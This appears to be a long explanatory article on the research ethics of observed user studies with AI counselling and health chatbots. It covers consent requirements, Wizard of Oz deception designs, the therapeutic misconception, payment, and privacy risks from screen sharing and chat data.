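# Ethics of user studies with AI counselling and health chatbots: consent, screen sharing, deception and debriefing

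## What happens in an observed session with an AI counsellor?

In user studies of AI counselling and health chatbots, people try a chatbot that offers emotional support or medical information while researchers record what they type and what they think of it. Many of these studies use observed sessions, in which a researcher or clinician watches a participant use the chatbot, live or through a recording. The ethical rules for these sessions come mostly from older codes for medical and psychological research, and cover consent, risk, privacy, deception and what researchers owe participants afterwards.

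### The Zenny sessions

*AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Yoo, Rodriguez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such project in enough detail to follow it from recruitment to transcript. The researchers built Zenny, a chatbot based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and interviewed 17 people with depression while each of them used it. The later journal version, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management* (Yoo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), has the same participants and many of the same quotations, so the two papers count as one study, though each gives procedural details that the other leaves out.

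The team recruited participants through ResearchMatch, a US registry of volunteers who have agreed to let researchers contact them. Ethics boards at two universities approved the plan, and ResearchMatch then checked the recruitment materials before anyone wrote to volunteers. Participants had to be adults living in the United States, have a clinician's diagnosis of major depressive disorder, and have used a chatbot such as ChatGPT more than once. They were between 18 and 66 years old. Most had been ill for a long time, with an average of almost 12 years among the 15 who gave a figure. Ten also had anxiety, and five had post-traumatic stress disorder.

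Sessions were one-to-one video calls on Microsoft Teams, planned for an hour, and lasted 35 to 80 minutes. The researchers advised people to join from a private place. At the start, a researcher went through the consent form and answered questions, and the participant signed electronically. The form listed crisis services, including the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The researchers also explained that the chat history might be stored on ChatGPT's server, without personal information attached. Participants then filled in a demographic survey. Finishing it earned them a $25 gift card however long the session lasted, so they could leave early without losing money.

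The team recorded sound, video and the shared screen, although participants could switch their cameras off. Zenny's website separately saved every chat to a research server. Otter.ai, an automated service, transcribed the recordings. The researchers replaced names with pseudonyms and kept the key in a document that only the principal investigator could open.

The interviewer first asked about the participant's depression, including the diagnosis, the treatment and who had helped. The participant then opened the chatbot, Zenny, in a browser and shared their screen. Four scripted scenarios appeared in random order. They were about setting small goals, explaining depression to a trusted person, getting out of the house, and finding a new therapist. Participants read each scenario aloud and exchanged typed messages with Zenny while the interviewer asked for their impressions. They could skip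 a scenario that seemed irrelevant to them.

Yoo and colleagues used the scripts as a safety measure because they feared that inviting people to type in their own troubles would be unpredictable and might cause distress. For the same reason, they let people use Zenny only during the interview, not at home. They deliberately left out crisis scenarios and tested many variations of the likely queries beforehand to check that the replies were not problematic.

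But participants could also ask Zenny their own questions, and nine did. Three of the nine questions were about medication: whether Remeron causes numbness, how long Vraylar takes to help with depression, and when to start an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant. Zenny's answer on SSRIs advised consulting a health professional, then listed signs that it might be time to consider one. Another participant wrote that she had postpartum depression in addition to her usual depression and wanted ways to begin overcoming it. For a few minutes, the session became an observed health consultation, which testing the four scripts in advance could not have fully covered.

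One participant became agitated while discussing difficult emotions about family members. The interviewer paused the session, checked whether the participant felt comfortable continuing, and pointed again to the crisis resources. The paper's first author, who had conducted more than 100 interviews with people with mental health problems, led or observed the sessions, and a clinical psychologist on the team had helped to plan the safeguards. No other participant reported distress afterwards. But a study of 17 people is a poor guide to how often participants become distressed, because one case in 17 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 30%.

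### Why counselling and health raise the stakes

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turn to language models for emotional support, warns that users may disclose highly personal information when they are emotionally vulnerable, and that the conversation can feel more private than it is. One user of the chatbot Zenny liked not having to worry about being judged, but she also thought that such information, in the wrong hands, could ruin a person's life and reputation. An observed session adds a human listener and a recording, although some people are drawn to chatbots because nobody is listening.

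The second worry is distress. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) cites recent incidents in which users suffered emotional distress, harmed themselves or died by suicide after chatbots had reinforced harmful thoughts. These incidents can't be used to estimate the risk of an hour-long session with a trained interviewer present, but they explain why a research team would avoid testing how its prototype responds to a person in crisis.

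People may also act on the chatbot's advice after the call. During her session, one Zenny user learned that her medication is commonly prescribed for bipolar disorder, which her clinician had not explained. The information was accurate, since doctors often prescribe such drugs for more than one condition, but Yoo and colleagues doubted that it would always help the relationship between patient and clinician. Another user, who had fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, called the suggestion to stay active "kind of a problem". The advice was wrong for this user, although it was reasonable for most people. An interviewer without a medical background might not notice either problem.

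### Other ways to run a session

The Zenny study was an interview built around a prototype, and its participants knew that a machine was replying. Researchers using this design sometimes withhold more information. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants knew they were talking to an AI that mimicked human behaviour and that researchers might analyse their logs. They did not know which conversational strategies the chatbot was following, and the interviewer revealed these in stages. Incomplete disclosure means withholding part of a study's design without stating anything false, while deception means deliberately giving participants a false belief. The two are not always easy to distinguish, and the researchers described their own design as having "deception elements".

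In a think-aloud, participants say what they are thinking while they use the system. In *An Evidence-Based AI Virtual Assistant for Young People*, a project on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, users tried the chatbot only during an online meeting with a researcher, and the developers and research team could read the saved chats. A think-aloud can also take place before the AI exists. In *The Acceptability of AI-Driven Resource Signposting to Young People*, users of a peer support app clicked through a mock-up showing how AI might suggest resources. The researchers warned participants that they might need reminders to keep talking, because thinking aloud can feel unnatural.

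Someone other than the researchers can also review the conversations afterwards. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 19 people aged 18 to 23 used a chatbot called CRBot on their own. It guided them through challenging and replacing distorted thoughts. An automated check looked for signs of suicidal thinking, the team read the logs several times a day, and mental health professionals could step in. Four other professionals then read the conversations while sharing their own screens and thinking aloud. This is less intrusive than watching users type, but if the automated check missed a worrying message, hours could pass before a person read it. In a supervised clinical study, such as the clinic study of Google's medical chatbot AMIE, a clinician oversees the conversation and can intervene.

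Two designs depend on hiding who is replying. In a label experiment, such as one in Hong Kong, researchers give everyone the same replies but tell some people that they come from a human and others that they come from an AI. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden human plays the machine. In *Conversational Physical Activity Coaches for Spanish and English Speaking Women*, participants spent 20 minutes texting what they believed was an automated chatbot, while a second researcher wrote the replies from a Google Voice number. The team told them the truth at the end of the interview. *Researching interactions between humans and machines*, a review of methods, notes that the technique lets researchers test abilities that no available machine has, but can leave people with false expectations of what machines can do.

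Participants also suspect fairly often that a human is writing the replies. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a customer-service study, 44.1% of participants reported that they had not known a human was replying. Another 29.6% had a slight suspicion, 21.2% a strong one, and 5.0% were certain. Some had noticed humour or spelling mistakes, and a few said the hidden human had accidentally revealed it. *Personally speaking*, a study of how people disclose personal matters to an assistant, classed only 13 of 27 participants as naive about the hidden human.

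The table gives the usual arrangement for each design; individual studies vary.

| Study type | Who watches | What is hidden | What is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with a prototype | An interviewer, live | Often nothing; sometimes the chatbot's strategy | Call and screen recording, transcript, chat log |
| Think-aloud | A researcher, live | Often nothing | Spoken thoughts, screen recording, any chat history |
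| Label experiment | Usually nobody live | Who or what wrote the replies | Ratings and survey answers |
| Wizard of Oz study | The hidden human, sometimes an interviewer too | That a human is replying | Messages, interview recording |
| Supervised clinical study | A clinician, live or through logs | Usually nothing about the AI | Chat log, health data, safety notes |

### Ethics boards and minimal risk

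An ethics board reviews research with people before it starts. In the United States, this board is called an institutional review board (IRB). Its duties come from the Common Rule, which governs research that federal agencies support, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces the rule's text in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). An IRB must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest.

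The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. It may also observe the consent process and the research, or send someone else to do so, which in a counselling study would put a second stranger in the room. Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and knowledge the study is likely to produce, and that participants are selected fairly. It also checks consent, privacy and, where appropriate, the monitoring of data for safety. Researchers normally need approval before they change an approved procedure, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard to a participant.

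When the board weighs risks, it considers those the research itself may cause and leaves aside the long-range effects of applying the findings, such as effects on public policy. For a study like Zenny's, it would consider the chance that a participant misuses an answer about antidepressants, but not the chance that favourable results encourage a health service to replace its counsellors.

How closely a board reviews a study depends heavily on whether the study poses more than minimal risk. Under the Common Rule, risk is minimal when the likelihood and severity of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. *351. Research Risks* (University of Nevada, Reno, 2026) gives the example of drawing a little blood from a healthy person. A minimal-risk study on the official list of eligible research can go through expedited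 review, in which the chair or an experienced member decides without a full meeting. Minimal risk is also one of the conditions for waiving informed consent.

The general definition of minimal risk doesn't say whose daily life to use as the standard, a problem that CTSpedia raises in *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"*. The separate definition for research with prisoners, in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), refers to "healthy persons". Suppose a participant with depression feels wretched on most days. If that person's own life set the standard, a researcher could cause a good deal of misery and still call the risk minimal, and the sickest people would get the least protection. Measuring against healthy people avoids this. It would also push more chatbot studies into full review, because a question about family that bores one person may badly upset another.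 For counselling research, the extra review seems worthwhile.

### The Belmont principles

The Common Rule is based on the Belmont Report (1979), written by a US national commission that Congress created in 1974. The report distinguishes practice, which aims solely at the good of an individual patient, from research, which aims at general knowledge. An activity with any element of research needs review, even if it also treats someone. Participants can easily lose sight of this distinction when they talk to a friendly chatbot. One participant said Zenny was like "having a peer support person in your pocket". A person who feels helped may start to believe that the session is treatment designed for their benefit, a mistake ethicists call the therapeutic misconception.

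Respect for persons, the first of the commission's three principles, means treating people as capable of making their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to. Informed consent follows from this principle, and the commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Payment can affect voluntariness. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), an interview study with people who have mental health disorders, participants could skip any question or stop at any time and still receive partial compensation. Zenny's participants kept the full $25 if they stopped early. When leaving means losing part of the payment, somebody short of money might sit through a painful conversation to get the full amount.

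Beneficence is the duty to do no harm, and to maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. These aims can conflict because, as the Belmont Report recognises, finding out what is harmful may expose people to harm. Leaving crisis scenarios out of the Zenny sessions protected 17 people, but it also meant that the study could not show how the chatbot handles a crisis, when a bad reply could do the most damage. Participants raised the subject anyway. The researchers were probably still right to leave these scenarios out, since a team can test crisis replies on invented messages before testing them on anyone with depression.

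Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission had in mind cases such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective syphilis treatment from poor Black men to watch the disease run its course. It wanted researchers to choose participants for reasons related to the research question, not because they were easy to find or manipulate. Recruiting people with depression to test a depression chatbot meets that standard. Excluding people can also be a problem. Wang and colleagues turned away volunteers whose questionnaire scores showed severe distress, and their 19 participants had fairly low average scores for depression and anxiety. This spared vulnerable people a risk but left the researchers with no evidence on how CRBot responds to severely distressed people, who may well use such a chatbot once it is public and no one is reading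 the logs.

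## What must participants know before they agree?

Informed consent is agreement to take part, given freely by someone who understands what the study involves and what its risks are. The Common Rule lists what researchers must tell people when seeking consent (Code of Federal Regulations, title 45, section 46.116, 2019).

### The legal and professional minimum

Researchers must explain the study in language people understand, give them a real opportunity to discuss and consider the decision, and minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence. They must tell people whatever a reasonable person would want to know before deciding. The consent form has to open with a short account of the main reasons for and against joining, and the rest can't be just a list of isolated facts. The form may not ask participants to give up legal rights. Even if a review board lets researchers change which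 facts they must disclose, it can't relax these conditions.

Researchers must then explain that the study is research, what it is for, how long it takes, what will happen and which procedures are experimental. They must describe foreseeable risks, any benefits people can reasonably expect, other treatments that might suit the participant, and how far they will keep records confidential. Participants also need someone to contact, and must know that they can refuse or leave without penalty. If the study collects identifiable information, researchers must explain on the form whether they may reuse it after removing the identifiers.

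Some further items apply only where appropriate, and several suit a chatbot session. One is a warning that the procedure may carry risks nobody can yet foresee, which is relevant because the chatbot writes a new reply each time. Another is an explanation of when the researcher may end the session without the participant's agreement.

Psychologists also work under the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). Standard 8.02 requires much of the same information as the Common Rule, including the purpose, procedures, risks, benefits, limits of confidentiality and right to withdraw. Participants must also be told the consequences of withdrawing and about any payment, which the Common Rule doesn't list. They must have a chance to ask questions and get answers.

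Standard 8.03, which Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* reproduce, requires psychologists to get consent before recording anyone's voice or image. It has exceptions for observation in public places and for some studies that use deception, but an ordinary video call with an interviewer fits neither. The interviewer should start recording only after the participant has agreed, even if the consent conversation takes place on the call. A screen recording with no face or voice may fall outside the wording of 8.03, but researchers would still have to describe it as one of the study's procedures.

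The APA is revising its ethics code. The draft it circulated in December 2024 has separate sections on informed consent and on technology (APA, 2024). The programme for *Ethics Committee Presents*, a set of APA convention sessions in August 2026, still referred to a "current draft".

### What an AI session adds

Section 46.116 does not mention AI, but its reasonable-person test covers most of what participants need to know about a chatbot. A reasonable person would want to know whether a human or a machine is replying. In *I Don't Trust AI*, Bates, Antor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 14 college-aged people who had received counselling. One of the six themes in their answers was an expectation of informed consent and transparency. All 14 came from one university, so the survey can't show how common this expectation is.

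Participants would also want to know which companies receive their words. The company that runs the language model does, and a transcription service may get the recording too, as it did in the Zenny study. Software used for analysis is easier to forget. After coding the survey answers themselves, Bates and colleagues put an anonymised copy through ChatGPT three times to compare its themes with their own. Their description of the consent materials covers purpose, procedures, risks, confidentiality and voluntary participation, but doesn't mention ChatGPT. One participant had written that counsellors could use AI for scheduling as long as they fed almost no patient information into it. Removing names lowered the risk, but someone with that view would probably have wanted to know about the use of ChatGPT before answering.

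Participants must also know who will read their conversations and how soon anyone would notice a problem. The consent form in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (2025) stated that staff would review conversations and monitor them twice a week. A participant could easily read "monitor" as a promise that someone would respond if she wrote that she was in danger. But staff checked two or three times a week, so several days could pass before anyone saw her message, and the stated purpose of the checks was to catch alarming comments by the chatbot.

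In *Assessing Mood With the Identifying Depression Early in Adolescence Chatbot (IDEABot)* (2023), Brazilian adolescents sent messages and audio to a chatbot on WhatsApp over 15 days. The researchers made clear that nobody listened to the audio immediately and that the chatbot was not a way to seek help. They also gave participants a psychiatrist's phone number and details of the national emergency line.

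### Two sets of consent terms

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me*, tested Thought-GPS, a chatbot that guides people through re-examining a distressing thought and marks signs of progress. Thirty US adults each talked to it about a problem of their own in a Zoom session of about an hour. When asking for consent, the researchers told participants that they would be talking to an AI tool, not a person; that the tool was for research and could not replace professional support; and that an outside company would process both sides of the conversation. Anyone uncomfortable with this could decline.

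The second set of terms is sample consent wording for researchers to adapt. It appears in the November 2026 revision of *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025), which presents software for placing a chatbot inside an online survey.

| What participants learn | Thought-GPS terms, as Xu and colleagues summarise them | Simple Chat template |
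|---|---|---|
| An AI is replying | Yes | Yes |
| Replies may be wrong or inappropriate | Not listed | Yes |
| The chatbot can't replace professional help | Yes | No |
| An outside company receives the text | Yes | Yes, with a space for its name |
| How long the text is kept | Not listed | Yes, for both the institution and the company |
| Who watches or reads the chat | Not listed | No |
| What happens if someone is at risk | Not listed | No |

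Xu and colleagues summarise the consent form rather than reproduce it, so it may have included more. Their participants almost certainly noticed the interviewer on the call, but they may not have known that the interviewer was allowed to pause or end the session if they became distressed, though no interviewer needed to.

The Simple Chat template covers data handling better than it covers participant care, which is understandable for software also used in experiments on politics and conspiracy theories. Researchers running a counselling study would have to add the missing information about care. They would also have to rethink the template's request that participants not enter anything that could identify themselves or other people. Someone describing a row with her sister, who is also her boss, may identify both of them without typing a name. Because the software stores each message exactly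 as typed, the form should say that stored messages may contain identifying details.

If the template for the consent form promises to store data "until" a certain date, a researcher has to delete the records and their backups by hand, because Simple Chat doesn't delete conversations automatically and its dashboard has no delete button. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues include this in a checklist and also warn that optional monitoring software can send prompts, replies and participant IDs to an additional company.

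### A model consent passage

The following passage is for an invented study of an invented chatbot, Fern. The study takes place over a live video call with adults who have low mood.

> We are doing this research study to learn how people with low mood use Fern, a chatbot we are still developing. It takes one video call of about an hour, and you can take a few days to decide. An AI writes all of Fern's replies, and some may be wrong, unhelpful or upsetting. Fern is not treatment, so we ask you to keep any appointments you have and to check with a doctor or pharmacist before changing a medicine. A researcher who is not a therapist will watch your screen and listen throughout the call, and we will record your screen and voice. If you seem to be at risk of serious harm, the researcher will stop the chat, talk to you and bring in our on-call psychologist, who may contact emergency services. Northgate,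 the company that runs the AI model, will receive everything you type and may keep it for up to 30 days. We will delete the recording after six months, but we will keep a transcript without your name for five years and may share it with other researchers. You can skip anything or leave at any time, and you will still get the full $30. If you ask within a month, we will also delete your data from our own servers. You can email Dr Lind with questions about the study, or the university's ethics board with questions about your rights.

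The opening sentence gives the purpose as learning, so that nobody mistakes the call for an appointment, and "still developing" shows that Fern is experimental. Participants get a few days to decide because the invitation may arrive on a bad day. The sentence about replies tells them who is writing and what the main foreseeable risk is. It includes the word "upsetting" because even an accurate reply can hurt.

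The sentence stating that Fern is not treatment also includes what to do about it, because participants would easily agree to a bare statement without thinking. It mentions medicines because participants ask about them, as some did in the Zenny sessions. The next sentence states that the observer has no clinical training, since a participant might otherwise assume that anyone watching a counselling session is a counsellor and would correct bad advice. It also includes a request for permission to record.

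The sentence on serious harm gives the order of events so that participants know, before they disclose anything, that the researcher can end the chat without their agreement and that confidentiality has a limit. The sentence about Northgate gives a period and names the company, because "a third party" is too vague to object to. The recording and the transcript have separate dates because the team keeps them for different lengths of time. Participants also learn there that other researchers may see the transcript.

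The promise of full payment follows the arrangement in the Zenny study. The deletion offer covers only "our own servers" because the university can't guarantee what Northgate does with its copy. The last sentence gives two contacts so that participants can complain about Dr Lind to someone else. A full form would also describe any expected benefit and, if the study posed more than minimal risk, what would happen after an injury.

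### Therapeutic misconception

Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz named the therapeutic misconception in 1982, after studying consent in psychiatric research. Some patients knew they had joined a study but still believed the researchers would choose a treatment to suit them, even though treatments were assigned at random. Participants in a chatbot study could make the same mistake. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to the full Thought-GPS system or to a version without progress markers, and a participant might have thought the team had picked the version that would help her more.

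In *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (2023), Zoha Khawaja and Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon applied the idea to users who underestimate a chatbot's limits and overestimate its ability to give therapeutic support. They traced the mistake to misleading marketing, the bond people form with the chatbot, harmful advice that results from biased design, and chatbots' failure to foster users' autonomy. People can make this mistake about a product without being in a study. In an observed session, a participant may make both this mistake and the older one, thinking that the chatbot works like a therapist and that the university has provided it to make her better.

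Thought-GPS shows how hard this is to avoid when the chatbot does something close to therapy. Before the chat, participants described a stressful situation, what would be different if the problem improved, and the feeling they wanted to address. The chatbot then took them through a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy, and the full version ended with a summary that included the heading "What you accomplished". The researchers had told the model to guide reflection and avoid diagnostic language. But afterwards participants filled in a questionnaire adapted from one that measures the alliance between patient and therapist, with "system" in place of "therapist". The researchers left out the questions about emotional bonds because they did not intend participants to bond with the system, though some may anyway.

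Many participants will also arrive with experience of getting help from AI. Bates and colleagues cite a US survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in which 13.1% had used generative AI for mental health advice. Of those users, 92.7% found it somewhat or very helpful. *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots* (Kusterbeck, 2025) quotes the ethicist Amitabha Palmer, who saw growing anecdotal evidence that people were using such tools as therapists. In a 2025 review of ethical writing on conversational AI in mental health, Rahsepar Meadi and co-authors found that 24 articles (23.8%) raised concerns about human-like design and deception. That percentage measures how often ethicists write about these concerns, and users may be misled more or less often.

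Sam Horng and Christine Grady (2003) distinguished therapeutic misconception from "therapeutic optimism", in which a person understands the study and hopes for the best. Some earlier chatbots have reduced symptoms of depression in trials, so a participant can hope to feel better after an hour with a new one without misunderstanding the study. If she cancels an appointment because she thinks the study has replaced her usual care, that is therapeutic misconception.

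A single line on a consent form does little to stop participants from misunderstanding what the chatbot is for after an hour of sympathetic replies. The IDEABot team had the chatbot restate the nature of the exchange in its first message, so the reminder appeared in the conversation, where the misunderstanding is likely to arise. The interviewer can also ask near the end what the participant thinks the chatbot was for. This is too late to inform consent, but the interviewer can still correct a mistaken belief before the participant acts on it.

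### Distress, payment and comprehension

Depression does not by itself make a person unable to consent. In a 1999 study, Appelbaum and colleagues found that women receiving outpatient treatment for depression generally understood and reasoned well about a research project. But the philosopher and physician Carl Elliott argued in 1997 that a severely depressed person may understand the risks perfectly and not care about them. A quiz about the consent form would miss this, because the person would still answer correctly.

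Elliott's argument is about severe depression, and most chatbot sessions are much less dangerous than the medical research he had in mind. Researchers running these sessions should consider how a person is deciding as well as what she knows. An interviewer can ask why she wants to take part and what would make her stop. If she answers that it doesn't matter what happens to her, the interviewer should postpone the session and respond to the remark itself. Sending the form a few days early also helps, because a decision that still holds the next day is less likely to come from a passing mood. In the Zenny study, participants went through the form with a researcher at the start of the call, so anyone who wanted to decline would have had to tell the researcher directly.

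The Common Rule sets no maximum payment, but the eCFR's rules for research with prisoners include a useful test. They say that any advantages of taking part must not be so large, compared with the person's ordinary circumstances, that they impair the ability to weigh the risks. By that test, whether a sum is too large depends on the participant's circumstances. Xu and colleagues paid $30 for about an hour. This seems reasonable for the time and effort, but it is enough to matter to someone short of money, and people who want the money may understate how bad they feel. In the Thought-GPS pilot, the screening survey asked people to affirm that they were comfortable discussing a personal concern with an AI, so applicants could see which answer led to the paid session.

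Not paying participants avoids the pressure that payment can create, and the IDEABot team didn't pay theirs, in line with Brazilian law. But poorer people then have to give their time for free or not take part. It is fairer to pay participants for their time, guarantee the money once the session begins, and screen for distress with questions that have no obvious right answer.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires researchers to organise the consent form so that people can understand it, but does not require them to check whether anyone has. The interviewer can check in a couple of minutes by asking the participant to explain the main points in her own words, correcting any mistakes and asking again. The best questions are about points where a mistaken belief could hurt someone: who is writing the replies, who else receives them, and how soon anyone would read a message about suicide.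 A participant who, after two explanations, still expects the chatbot to alert a doctor should not start the session. Participants should also receive a copy of the form, which the regulations require when there is a written one, because they may need its telephone numbers after the call.

### When the conversation turns to something unexpected

Consent at the start covers what the participant could reasonably foresee. If she agreed to try a chatbot for setting small goals and ends up typing about an assault, the recording contains something she did not expect when she signed. Under the Common Rule, researchers promise, where appropriate, to share significant new findings that might affect a participant's willingness to continue. A disclosure during a chat is not a finding of the study, but the reason for the promise still applies because the facts on which she based her decision have changed.

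The interviewer can pause the chat and ask something like: "This has become more personal than we planned. Would you like to go on, change the subject or stop? And are you happy for us to keep this part of the recording?" Participants should answer the two questions separately, since they may want to continue talking but not want the research team to have the video. If a participant doesn't want the recording kept, the interviewer should stop recording at once and note which part to delete.

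Asking for consent again after every sad remark would be too burdensome, and people would soon learn to say yes without thinking. A workable rule is to ask again when the conversation brings a risk or a kind of information that the consent form did not cover. For example, a question about medication would require new consent in a study that had promised to discuss only daily routines, but more sadness of the kind the participant came to talk about would not.

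Participants in unsupervised studies need a way to change their minds by themselves, because no researcher is there to ask whether they still consent. In the IDEABot study, they could delete messages and audio they had already sent, using WhatsApp's own button, or contact the team if they wanted the chatbot to stop writing. Studies can also collect less information. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (2026) showed people a fictional chatbot scenario and did not ask about personal trauma or current crises. This avoids most unexpected disclosures, but it can only show how people respond to a description.

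### What published studies report

When a paper doesn't mention consent, the researchers may have obtained it but not said so to save space, or they may have analysed data that didn't require consent.

A paper may also have a legitimate reason to report consent without full ethical approval. For example, an ethics board judged the quit-smoking study exempt, but the researchers still obtained written consent.

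*Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth* (2025) found that 35 of 39 studies did not address the ethical aspects of the chatbots. The review checked whether studies examined matters such as privacy and safety as part of their findings, so any of those 35 could still have obtained proper consent from every participant and parent.

Readers have to look beyond the paper to learn whether researchers obtained consent. For research under the Common Rule, the institution or its board must keep approved sample consent forms for at least three years after the research ends, so an author or board could often answer the question with one email. For federally supported clinical trials, one approved form must also be posted on a public website within 60 days of the last participant's final visit. Most chatbot interviews are not clinical trials, but researchers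 could still publish the form as an appendix, because a sentence confirming informed consent doesn't show whether anyone told participants who was watching or which company kept their words.

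## What does screen sharing reveal about participants?

A participant who shares a screen usually expects to show the researcher one chatbot conversation. The researcher may also see who emailed the participant during the call, and several companies may keep copies of what the participant typed or said.

### Where the data go

In an invented example, a participant on a recorded video call types "My sister Ana found my antidepressants" and then reads the chatbot's reply aloud. The table shows what happens to that sentence in a typical set-up, similar to the one in the Zenny study.

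| Where the sentence goes | Who can read it | What else can leak there |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's device | The participant, and anyone in the room or with access to the device | Browser history, saved chats |
| Video platform | The interviewer and colleagues on the call; possibly the company, depending on encryption and terms | Notifications, other tabs, past chats, account name |
| Recording | Anyone with access to the file | Face, voice, and anything on screen that the interviewer missed |
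| Transcription service | The company, and anyone who can log in to the team's account | Names spoken aloud, small talk before and after the chat |
| Chatbot provider | The company, including staff who check for abuse | Account details and, in the participant's own account, earlier chats |
| Research server | The team and its IT administrators; later perhaps other researchers | The participant number that links the chat to survey answers |

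The shared screen is the hardest part to control because it changes without warning. A reminder from a clinic can pop up. ChatGPT lists the titles of past chats beside the current one, and a title such as "Questions for divorce lawyer" can suggest that the participant is considering divorce. If the chatbot's memory is on, a reply may mention something the participant typed months ago. An interviewer can look away, but the information stays in the recording until somebody edits it out.

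Participants often know little about what happens to their chat data afterwards. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Seventeen had only vague notions of how companies might store or use their data. Seven believed that health regulations such as HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of medical records, protected their chats. HIPAA covers certain healthcare organisations and the businesses that work for them, but not most chatbot companies. People who hold this belief will probably still hold it during a study session, and a hospital's logo on the consent form could strengthen it.

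Ana has not consented to the study. US regulators faced a similar problem around 2000, after a man in Virginia read a questionnaire that Virginia Commonwealth University had sent to his adult daughter for a study of twins and found questions about his health, including depression. The regulators criticised the university's ethics board for not considering whether relatives were also research subjects. Chatbot researchers usually don't ask about relatives, and they couldn't seek Ana's consent without telling her what her sister had said. But they can replace her name before anyone else reads the transcript, and change "my sister" to "a relative" where the analysis doesn't depend on it.

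### What a reader can infer

Someone reading a chat can also infer things the participant never typed. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) studies how people react when an AI makes such inferences. It gives the example of a woman who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. From that request alone, a language model can guess at her job, her health and how she gets on with her manager.

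Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their exported chat histories to a web tool called the Reflective Layer. It took up to 100 of each person's most recent conversations and up to four of their messages from each. One OpenAI model extracted facts from the messages, and a stronger one drew inferences from those facts and scored how sensitive each inference was. Participants chose one inference to rate from each of six categories, such as relationships and goals, and the tool then added the most sensitive remaining inference from each.

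Most participants were more curious than upset, and their average comfort across 215 inferences was 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. One woman had not expected the tool to infer that she might be socially isolated. Another was reminded of a hard period of caregiving and study, and was startled by how much she had shared with OpenAI. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. These participants knew AI well and could look at their inferences in private, so a less experienced group with a researcher reading along might have been less comfortable.

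Some of the tool's inferences about participants came from text that was not about them. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Other text came from a second user of a shared account. An observer scrolling through someone's history could make the same mistake and, if the account was shared, would also be reading the private messages of a person who had never heard of the study.

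Participants were much more comfortable with the AI platform using an inference to improve their chats (3.75) than with advertisers using it (2.58). People who confide in ChatGPT may still object if a research team passes the same material to a transcription company.

Monteiro and colleagues limited how much of this material they saw during their 90-minute Zoom sessions. Participants had to share their screens only during the introduction, before they began exploring their inferences. The team never collected raw chats, and collected an inference only if the participant chose to share it. Participants could also describe a reaction without revealing what had caused it.

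Some copies remained because the team recorded the sessions and had them transcribed automatically. It also sent the selected messages back to OpenAI through its API, which lets outside software use a model. Participants knew all of this before they consented. The researchers chose settings that kept the text out of model training, but OpenAI's terms governed any logs the company kept to monitor for abuse.

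The arrangement also limited the evidence the researchers could collect. They could learn that someone had rated an accurate inference as very uncomfortable without learning what it was about. Participants decided which examples to discuss, so the most sensitive ones may be missing from the interviews. That is acceptable in a study of people's reactions, but in a study of whether a chatbot gives safe advice about medication, the same arrangement would prevent researchers from seeing the replies they need to judge.

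### Other ways to show less

A study account, which the team sets up and lends to the participant, keeps the participant's past chats, saved memories and real name off the screen. If the team doesn't clear the account or make a new one for each session, the next participant may find the previous one's conversation in the sidebar. But the chatbot starts with no information about the participant, while at home it might draw on months of earlier chats, so the study may misjudge how people use a chatbot they know well.

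Sharing one window instead of the whole desktop hides most notifications and other programs. Other tabs in that browser window may still be visible, so a new window with only one tab is better. However, the interviewer won't see the participant check the chatbot's advice with a search engine in another window. This matters in a study of trust in health advice, although the interviewer can ask about it afterwards.

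Kwesi and colleagues let participants keep their cameras off while the interviewer stayed visible. Turning the camera off hides a participant's face and home, but their voice can still identify them, and the interviewer cannot see whether they are crying. Participants also did not share chats or usage logs, so the researchers could not check what participants said about their own habits.

Asking participants to join from a private place protects them from relatives and flatmates, but excludes people who have no such place. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed a woman who had no friends at the time and lived in a rural area with a family that didn't really understand her problems. Someone in her position might find a chatbot especially useful but struggle to arrange a private hour. Headphones help because relatives then hear only her side of the call. A research team with some money could also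 pay for a private room.

When a study involves patients, the hospital can delete identifiers before data leave its systems, so neither the university nor the AI company receives them. One method HIPAA allows is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and all parts of a date except the year. With only the year, researchers can't tell whether a patient's mood fell a week or ten months after a change of medicine, unless the hospital first converts the dates into intervals. Identifiers are harder to remove from chats than from forms, because name-removal software would probably miss a remark such as "I'm the only midwife on the island".

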